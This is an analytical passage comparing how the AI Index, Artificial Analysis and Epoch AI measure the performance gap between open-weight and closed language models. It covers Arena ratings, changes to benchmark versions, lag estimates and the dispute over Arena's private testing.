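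The two editions also differ on the lead in January 2024. The ratings in the 2024 table imply a lead of 8.96% for that month, while the 2025 edition reports 8.04%. Arena re-estimates its ratings as votes come in, which may explain the difference. On MMLU, the 2025 edition reports that closed models led by 15.9 points at the end of 2023, while the earlier table implies 19.4.

By the end of 2024, closed models' lead on MMLU had fallen to 0.1 points. Stanford HAI attributed this mainly to Meta's Llama 3.1, followed by other open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3. Saturation of the benchmark must also have contributed, because in Epoch AI's tests that December, the closed model o1 scored 20 points higher than the best open-weight model on GPQA Diamond.

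Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still uses Arena ratings, but it draws on a new copy of the whole rating history, taken in March 2026 with Arena's "style control" switched on. This setting statistically adjusts the ratings for features such as the length and formatting of answers, which addresses roughly the weakness that the imitation study had exposed. In the new history, the closed models' lead shrinks from 174 points in May 2023, when GPT-4 faced Vicuna-13B, to 7 points in August 2024. It then grows to 49 points by March 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 at 1,454.

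The table below puts the Arena figures from all three editions together. The last column applies the rating formula to the lead in points.

| Edition | Date | Closed lead | Points | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January 2024 | 8.96% | 103 | 64% |
| 2025 | January 2024 | 8.04% | – | – |
| 2025 | February 2025 | 1.70% | 23 | 53% |
| 2026 | May 2023 | 15.2% | 174 | 73% |
| 2026 | August 2024 | 0.5% | 7 | 51% |
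| 2026 | February 2025 | 0.4% | 5 | 51% |
| 2026 | March 2026 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 49 | 57% |

The editions show that the gap narrowed a great deal during 2024, but their figures do not form a single series. For February 2025, the 2025 edition has a Google model leading DeepSeek's best by 23 points, while the 2026 edition has OpenAI's o1 leading DeepSeek-R1 by 5. Style control, later votes or a different day in February could each have changed which model led. A trend is best measured within the 2026 edition, because only its figures share one method.

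Stanford HAI describes the gap as closing in 2024 and reopening in 2025, with a low of 7 points in August 2024, five months before R1's release. But R1 is an open-weight model, and its deficit in February 2025 was smaller, at 5 points. The difference between 5 and 7 points is too small to mean anything. Another chart in the same edition gives the leading version of Claude Opus 4.6 a score of about 1,510 instead of 1,503, a discrepancy about as large as the whole August 2024 gap.

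The widening to 49 points is more substantial. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B helped produce the near-tie of August 2024, but Meta's ratings stopped rising in early 2025. By March 2026 its best model was rated 1,335, which was 168 points behind the leader. Stanford HAI adds that six of the top ten models on Arena were closed. That count must come from another list, because the edition's own chart of the top fifteen contains no open-weight models.

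The May 2023 figure also allows a rough check on GPT-4 as a judge. The 2024 edition reprints ratings from another 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4 judged answers to the Vicuna questions. Vicuna-13B received 974, slightly more than ChatGPT's 966, and GPT-4 received 1,348. GPT-4 rated its own answers 374 points above Vicuna-13B's, while human voters put the difference at 174. The prompts were different, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole discrepancy, but a model's ratings of its own answers are a poor basis for a gap estimate.

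### What a 3.3% lead means

Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap for March 2026 as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in the text. The first is the gap divided by the closed model's rating (49 ÷ 1,503), and the second is the gap divided by the open model's rating (49 ÷ 1,454).

Neither percentage has a fixed meaning, because the Arena scale, like the item response scale, has no natural zero. Suppose Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating. The models would stand at 503 and 454, and the lead would become 9.7%. If Arena added 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 2.0%. Every prediction about votes would stay the same, since the formula uses only the difference of 49 points:

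1 / (1 + 10^(−49/400)) = 0.57

The closed model should therefore win about 57% of votes against the open one. In a hundred comparisons, that is 57 wins to 43.

The same point lead also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise. A 49-point lead would have been 3.9% in January 2024, when the leader had 1,252 points, and it is 3.3% with the leader at 1,503. Percentages also make large differences look small, so a gap can stay "in single digits" while voters clearly prefer one side. At a rating of 1,503, a 9% lead would be about 135 points, enough to win more than two votes in three.

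A win rate is easier to interpret, but it still doesn't measure ability. A closed model could win 57% of votes by splitting the votes on the 86% of prompts that are easy enough for both models to answer equally well, and winning every vote on the other 14% (43% + 14% = 57%). It could also win 57% by being slightly better on every prompt. These are very different gaps for someone who needs help only with the hard prompts, but readers can't distinguish them from the ratings alone.

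The two kinds of evidence gave very different results for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI, it had only matched the first version of GPT-4, which was by then 16 months old. Yet in August 2024, Arena's voters rated the best open-weight model almost level with the best closed model. Most voters probably weren't asking questions hard enough to reveal a difference between the models.

The AI Index gives no time lag, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The leading closed model's rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 49-point gap equals about six and a half months. This estimate assumes steady progress between the two dates and depends on the period chosen. From early 2023, when OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322, to February 2025, the top rating rose only about 4 points a month, so 49 points would equal about a year.

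### The gap between countries

Stanford HAI also reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and the best Chinese model in March 2026. *Technical Performance* (2026), the online summary of the chapter, lists this separately from the gap between open-weight and closed models. The American model is again Claude Opus 4.6, but the Chinese one is ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a closed model. It scored 1,464, which is 10 points above GLM-5, the best open-weight model. The American lead of 39 points corresponds to winning about 56% of votes.

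The published percentages slightly understate the difference between the two gaps because they use different divisors. The 2.7% is a share of the lower rating, and the 3.3% is a share of the higher one. Dividing both gaps by the lower rating would give 2.7% and 3.4%, or 2.6% and 3.3% with the higher rating.

Readers could easily confuse the gap between open-weight and closed models with the gap between Chinese and American models, because the two were identical in the 2025 edition. The best closed model was then American and the best open-weight model was Chinese, so both gaps came from the same two ratings and equaled 1.70%. By March 2026, a closed Chinese model had overtaken the open-weight models on Arena, so the best Chinese model was no longer the best open-weight model.

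The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contains a different mix-up. It keeps the 2.7% and the 3.3% apart, but it describes the American lead as having collapsed to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points" in May 2023. The earlier numbers, which Stanford HAI had given for the end of 2023, are differences in the share of correct answers on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval. They cannot be compared with 2.7%, which is a percentage of an Arena rating. On Arena, the American lead was 9.26% in January 2024, so it did shrink, but from a much lower starting point than the article suggests.

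### The dispute over Arena data

All these figures depend on Arena's ratings being fair to both open-weight and closed models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that they are not. They studied 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about two million comparisons, and concluded that a few large companies had advantages that most developers lacked.

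Their main objection is that Arena let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model under cover names, then publish only the one they liked best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many versions can raise a company's rating by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each measured rating by 10 points up or down, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average, nearly three times the gap that the AI Index found for August 2024.

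Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often and removed fewer of them. They estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the data, with Google and OpenAI receiving about 20% each. Arena had dropped 205 of the 243 models from its comparisons without notice, and 64% of those dropped were open. Companies can train on the votes and prompts they receive. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test made of Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%.

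The researchers disclose a stake in the matter. Several of them, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models in Arena. The study began after they noticed that Arena was showing one of these models less often than closed rivals.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect of choosing the best version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also disputed that private testing could add 100 points or more, and put the open models' share at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. The disagreement over share is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight ones, 38.6% altogether.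 Closed models have about 60% by either count.

The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies could try dozens of models and quietly withdraw the ones that did badly. The promised new votes correct ratings that were high by luck, but they don't remove the advantage a company gains by picking the version whose manner voters enjoy most, because voters will go on enjoying it. Such a model is better at winning Arena votes but may be no better at anything else. Style control should remove only the part of this advantage that comes from the features it adjusts for.

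The errors can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look too wide or too narrow. Extra exposure and extra data favour closed models, which would make the gap look too wide. But the heaviest private testing that Singh and colleagues found was by Meta, then the best-known open-weight developer. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions and made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. While such a rating stands, open-weight models look closer to the frontier than the model people can download would justify.

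## Composite scores from Artificial Analysis

Many Arena questions are too easy to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis gives models much harder tasks and averages the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Developers and business buyers follow the company's rankings closely, according to VentureBeat, and news reports often quote the difference between two of these scores as the gap between open-weight and closed models. But Artificial Analysis replaces some of the tests several times a year, and one of the largest changes in the gap during 2026 happened within four days, between the same two models.

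### How the Intelligence Index is built

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0.1 in November 2026. It combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

The largest knowledge-work test is AA-Briefcase, in which a model produces the documents for simulated office projects, each with thousands of source files. In the coding category, FrontierCode 2.0 requires a model to make changes to real open-source projects, and a change that fails any essential check receives no credit. The science tests include 40 research-level physics problems from the CritPt collection. The general category tests factual knowledge and includes a shortened, corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam.

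The index is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Here s is the model's score on a test, from 0 to 100, and w is the test's share of the total weight. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so a score ten points higher on it adds 1.5 points to the index.

AA-Briefcase gives a rating like Arena's instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 above Claude Fable 5 by 146 points on this test. Under the current formula, that lead would add 0.073 to the test score and 1.1 points to the index.

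Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, with the same instructions for every model, so the index avoids most of the problems with self-reported scores. However, language models mark some of the answers. AA-Briefcase has two panels of three judges each, and all six judges are closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis uses panels to limit each judge's bias towards models from its own developer. Any remaining bias would favour closed models, because no open-weight developer has a model on either panel.

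Most leading models can spend more or less effort on an answer, and Artificial Analysis usually quotes the best result. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model scored 38 on version 5.0 at low effort and 50 at its best setting. This 12-point difference equals the gap Artificial Analysis reported between the best closed and open-weight models when it launched version 5.0.

A gap of one or two points on the index means little, partly because some of its tests are short. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks but makes up 15% of the index. If a model solves about half of them, a different but equally hard set of 70 tasks would typically change its score on the test by about 6 points, and its index score by 0.9 points. Some of this variation cancels out when two models are compared, since both get the same tasks.

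### Changes between January and November 2026

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index between January and November. The table shows each test's percentage weight in three of them. For version 4.0, it shows only which tests were included.

| Test | Subject | 4.0 (January) | 4.1 (June) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | professional work | ✓ | 20 | 10 | – |
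| τ-Bench | customer service | ✓ | 14 | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase | office projects | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| AutomationBench-AA | business software | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | long documents | – | – | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | ✓ | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | ✓ | 8 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode | open-source projects | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research | – | – | – | 15 |
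| CritPt | physics | ✓ | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | ✓ | 6 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | ✓ | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | facts and false claims | ✓ | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-LCR | long texts | ✓ | 6 | 5 | – |
| IFBench | following instructions | ✓ | – | – | – |

Four of the ten tests in the index in January remained in October, all in revised form. Tests added since January made up 55% of the weight in October.

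Artificial Analysis made many of these changes because models had saturated the older tests, including IFBench, which it dropped in June, and GPQA Diamond, which it dropped in September. To make the index harder to game, it also doubled the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers to 40% on 4 September, then raised it to 60% with version 5.0 on 27 October. The study of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lag almost twice as far behind on private tests, so these increases could be expected to widen the gap even if the models stayed the same.

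Some versions changed very little. In August, version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the language models that mark three of the tests. Artificial Analysis reported that most scores moved by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points.

### The published gap

The table below gives the gap at dates for which both scores come from the same version. An asterisk marks a model whose developer had not yet released the weights.

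| Date | Version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.0, applied later | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 | DeepSeek V3 0324, 22 | 13 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| 20 April 2026 | 4.0 | three models, 57 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 3 |
| 30 April 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 | 16 |
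| 17 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3*, 57 | 3 |
| 23 October 2026 | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 46 | 12 |

The January scores are from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about the launch of version 4.0. The first four rows all use that version, so they can be compared over time. The gap fell from 13 points to 6 in a year. It briefly reached 3 points when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026), then doubled within ten days when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

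The gap is larger on the hardest tests than on the overall average. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and other closed models with the three leading open-weight models of April. The best open-weight score was 9 points behind the best closed score on Humanity's Last Exam and 15 behind on both CritPt and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard. The overall gap was 6 points, so open-weight models must have been much closer on some of the other tests. The size of the overall gap therefore depends heavily on the weight given to the hard tests.

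The June gap depends on which closed model counts as the leader. Artificial Analysis noted that Claude Fable 5, launched a week earlier, was unavailable on 16 June. The best closed model available that day was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points, which would make the gap 12 points instead of 16. By the next day, the data included Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 and reduced the gap to 9 points, or 5 against Opus 4.8.

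In July, Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, came within three points of Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the top three models came from three different developers. A week later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61, one point more than Fable 5.

Unreleased weights made a much larger difference in October. Artificial Analysis announced that the open-weight gap had widened from 3 points to 12, but it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, and Moonshot did not release that model's weights until 4 November. The best models that people could download on 27 October were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. By the usual definition of open-weight, the gap that day was 26 points.

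EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on 4 December. That matches Kimi's score of 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis gave it 65 points that month. Kimi was still at 46, so the gap to the best closed model was 19 points.

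The article also says that Kimi at times ranked fourth overall. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* did rank it fourth, with 55 points, but that was on version 4.3.2. On version 5.0, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, so Kimi could not have ranked higher than seventh.

### The same models under different versions

Models that Artificial Analysis scored under two versions show how much of a change comes from the index itself.

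| Model | Access | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 60 (v4.0) | 55 (v4.1) | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 65 (v4.0) | 60 (v4.1) | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 52 (v4.0) | 44 (v4.1) | −8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 54 (v4.0) | 43 (v4.1) | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | open-weight | 54 (v4.0) | 42 (v4.1) | −12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 58 (v4.3.2) | 58 (v5.0) | 0 |
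| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 53 (v4.3.2) | 57 (v5.0) | +4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 55 (v4.3.2) | 46 (v5.0) | −9 |

GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6 points under version 4.0 and by 12 under version 4.1, although neither model had changed. Kimi's score fell from 54 to 43. It would have fallen only to about 50 if every score had dropped by the same proportion, but the new mix of tests and weights lowered open-weight models' scores more than closed models'.

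The October change was even larger relative to the gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded the older scores on 23 October, when only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi, by 3 points. Four days later, the same two models were 12 points apart on the new version of the index, and the revision accounts for all of that increase.

Some open-weight models lost far more. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 52, one point less than the much larger GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* later listed GLM-5.2 at 34 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, lists Qwen 3.8 27B at 20 on version 5.0.1. The near-tie in August therefore depended heavily on the tests in use then.

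The newer versions have more private questions, but they also have longer and harder tasks, and the published totals do not separate the two effects. A badly configured outside host is unlikely to explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's low score, because the model's weights were not yet public and the test presumably ran on Moonshot's own service. Open-weight models also do not trail closed models on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although Gemini's overall index score was 50 and DeepSeek's was 32.

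Version 5.0 is probably a better guide to how the newest models handle long, unfamiliar tasks. But the 3-point gap in July and the 12-point gap in October come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that open-weight models fell behind in those three months.

### The Progress Index

Calculating a lag requires scores for old and new models on the same scale, which the Intelligence Index seldom provides. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) keeps an online gallery of language models, with index scores copied from Artificial Analysis. When he updated it in early November, 87 of the models in it had pages on the company's site, but only 15 had a total score on version 5.0 of the index.

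Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, with version 5.0. Like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, it combines the company's test results using item response theory, so adding a harder test should not lower the scores of existing models. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index to chart open-weight and closed models over time and the Intelligence Index for current rankings.

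The Substack newsletter datamager had already tried something similar in the summer of 2026. Its writer noticed that the top Intelligence Index score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61, even though models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The writer recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive, held the scores of existing models fixed, and used them to work out the difficulty of each new test. On the resulting scale, open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after closed models. Kimi K3 later scored 1,846 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,900, the smallest gap in the series.

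The newsletter also estimated that the closed frontier was rising by 302 to 519 points a year. At those rates, the 54 points between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol equal roughly one to two months. This estimate is shorter than most others for that summer, and it relies on tests from before Artificial Analysis made most of the index private.

A common scale reduces the effect of changing tests, but part of any change in the lag could still come from the tests. For example, if open-weight models are weaker on private tests, their estimated ability will fall relative to closed models as private tests replace public ones.

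### Raschka's lags on the Progress Index

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to calculate lags for major open-weight releases from 2024 onwards. Each lag is the time between the day a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
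|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

When Raschka wrote on 3 December 2026, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had beaten 337.

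If no open-weight model scores above 337 before the end of January, the lag will reach 152 days. New closed models don't affect the lag, because it is counted from the date closed models first reached 337. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, widened the score gap but did not change the time lag.

The EconoTimes article says that Kimi reached the earlier closed level "within 93 days", but it took Kimi 64 days. The other 29 days passed between the release of Kimi's weights and Raschka's article. Averaging the lag over those 29 days, as Epoch AI does over longer periods, would give about 79 days.

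Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December, was the best American open-weight model. Its score of 323 matched a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, so it was 177 days behind when Raschka wrote. The best Chinese open-weight model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one.

The estimated lag for Llama 3.1 405B depends heavily on the method. Counting back Raschka's 71 days from the model's release gives 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o was released. Epoch AI's 2024 report instead matched Llama with the first version of GPT-4, released 16 months before it. The matching rule probably explains part of the difference, but the two analyses also used different tests.

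The 31-point gap on 3 December gives a rough idea of how long open-weight models might need to catch up with Claude Fable 5.2. The highest closed-model score was at least 323 on 9 June and 368 five months later, so it rose by at most 9 points a month. At that pace, open-weight models would need at least 3.4 months to gain 31 points, though they could improve faster or more slowly than closed models did.

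### Bulatov's series

Yaroslav Bulatov made a longer series in June 2026, before the Progress Index existed. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, he applied version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to all models, including those from 2023. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. For each of the 23, he measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score or higher.

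The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus. Only four months earlier, Arena's voters had rated the best open-weight and closed models almost equal. The lag later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The lowest value was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. The latest was 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4.

Using one version throughout removes the jumps between versions, but models from 2023 score so low on the difficult tests of 2026 that their order is partly noise. On version 4.1, for example, the small model Solar Mini ranks above larger models that were stronger when it came out. Bulatov noticed this and removed the model by hand. Smaller errors of the same kind could remain, and near the bottom of the scale a one-point difference could match an open-weight model with a closed one several months older or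 newer.

The choice of version also affects the recent end of the series. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a few days after Kimi K2.6. It scored one point higher than Kimi K2.6 on version 4.1, so it counts as a new open-weight record, but it had scored two points lower on version 4.0. If Bulatov had used the older version, DeepSeek V4 Pro would not have been in his series, and the smallest lag would have been different.

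Bulatov points out that his lag doesn't measure the distance to the best closed model. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a closed model that was only 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 9 points higher than GLM-5.2.

### The forecast of no gap by 3 December 2026

Doubleword's forecast from the same period extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to zero on 3 December 2026. Doubleword presented the date half as a joke and argued against it with its other result, that the average lag across 18 measures had stayed flat at just under five months.

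The two results can both be correct, because the lag of a combined score is not the average of the separate lags. If closed models improve steadily, the gap on each test is the lag L multiplied by r, the points that closed models gain per month. For a combined score with weights w, the lag is

combined lag = (w₁r₁L₁ + w₂r₂L₂ + …) ÷ (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

The lag on a composite index is weighted toward the tests on which closed models improve fastest. Suppose an index gives equal weight to coding and general knowledge. Closed models gain 4 points a month in coding, where open-weight models are 1.5 months behind, and 1 point a month in knowledge, where they are 8.5 months behind. The two lags average 5 months. But open-weight models trail by 6 points in coding and 8.5 points in knowledge, so they trail by 7.25 points on the index. Closed models gain 2.5 points a month on the index, which makes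 the lag only 2.9 months.

The fall that Doubleword found was mostly in coding. If closed models were also improving fastest in coding, that fall would have lowered the combined lag even though the average stayed the same.

Raschka's measurements happen to be from the same day as the forecast. The lag on the Progress Index was 93 days, or about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind at its release.

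The forecast also failed on the Intelligence Index, the measure it was about. Claude Fable 5.1, available since 1 September, scored 50 on version 5.0, above Kimi's 46, so the lag on that version was at least 93 days on 3 December. The results on the older version 4.3.2 are more favorable to the forecast, because Kimi had beaten Fable 5.1 by 55 points to 53 and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 between 4 September and 23 October, so the lag on 3 December was between 41 and 90 days.

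## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's scale for comparing models released years apart. Like the Progress Index, it uses item response theory, but it combines results from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI has used it twice to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Applying a stricter matching rule to the same data raises the May estimate to six months.

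### How Epoch AI fits the scale

The calculation starts from an incomplete table of models, benchmarks and scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three unknowns that the fit has to find: a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the same function as in the simpler formula that CAISI uses. The slope controls how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4.

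| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well if their ability is near its difficulty, but much weaker models all score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%. WeirdML separates models of similar ability less well but works over a wider range.

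Real scores scatter around the expected ones, by an amount that Epoch AI assumes is largest for an expected score of 50%:

standard deviation = 2s√(p(1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level. If s is 10 percentage points, the scatter is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The fit estimates s for each benchmark, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence on the models' estimated capabilities.

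Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so a model does not score higher merely because it is newer or closed.

A model needs at least four results to receive a score, and the current version also requires four of them to be between 10% and 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was in Epoch AI's data in May but had no ECI score, presumably because it had too few results. Epoch AI's May estimate therefore did not include it.

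Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, and warns in its *FAQ* that scores may "shift slightly" even for models with no new results. Over several months, new data and changes to the fit can together move scores a lot. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 144, about 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, its score was 147, less than 3 points below GPT-5.

### What a point means

Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

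An 8-point gap on the index can look very wide or fairly narrow in test scores, depending on the benchmark. Suppose one model is 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty and another is 4 points below. Based on the slopes in the table, they should score about 70% and 30% if the benchmark is ARC-AGI, and about 58% and 42% if it is WeirdML.

Epoch AI also gives a rough conversion from index points to task length. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

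According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. One point is about 26 days of progress at the faster rate and two months at the slower rate.

### The October 2025 estimate

For its first ECI estimate, Epoch AI compared the best score of any model with the best open-weight score from January 2023 to October 2025. For every ECI level that both had reached, it measured how much later open-weight models got there. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, although the headline gave three months. The average difference between the best scores at a given time was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

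Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch AI counted it as catching up after about 14 months. Epoch AI also rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, although Llama scored 128 and Claude 130. The estimated gap was therefore zero for the seven weeks between Llama's release and that of OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024.

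Without this allowance for noise, Llama would have been at least ten weeks behind, because GPT-4o had scored slightly higher in May 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 report, which used different tests and matched models differently, put the same model 16 months behind.

An average gap of 7 points also seems too large for an average lag of 3.5 months. At 14 points a year, 7 points would take six months, and at the slower rate, over a year. One reason for the mismatch is that a small deficit could count as zero lag while still adding to the gap in points. Another is that the average lag covered only levels that open-weight models had already reached, which excluded GPT-5's level, while the average gap included the distance to GPT-5.

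Epoch AI warned that the gap at the end of October 2025 probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 did not yet have enough results for a score. The best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, more than 10 points behind GPT-5. In the data that Epoch AI used in May 2026, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had 145.8 points, 4.4 fewer than GPT-5 Pro, the leading closed model in October. Later testing and refitting had removed more than half of the apparent gap.

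### The May 2026 estimate

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated the estimate for Epoch AI with a different procedure. It covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and works as follows:

1. For a given day, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. Draw benchmark scores at random from the full data set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will appear several times in the new set and others not at all. Fit the index to the new set, and repeat the whole process many times. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling.
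3. Compare the open-weight model with each model that has held the highest score, always using scores from the same resample. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of resamples, it counts as having caught up. In a thousand resamples, 50 wins would be enough.
4. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was one that the open-weight model had caught up with. The number of days since then is the lag for the day in question.
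5. Do the same for every day in the period and average the results.

The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher ECI score, rather than only to score higher in 5% of resamples.

The score gap is the best score overall minus the best open-weight score on each day, so it needs no matching rule. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

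Edwards and Emberson compare the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the general rate of 14 points a year, 8 points correspond to about seven months, much closer to the six-month gap under the strict rule than to the headline gap of four months. Together, the headline figures of 8 points and four months would mean that the frontier gains 24 points a year, far faster than Epoch AI has measured.

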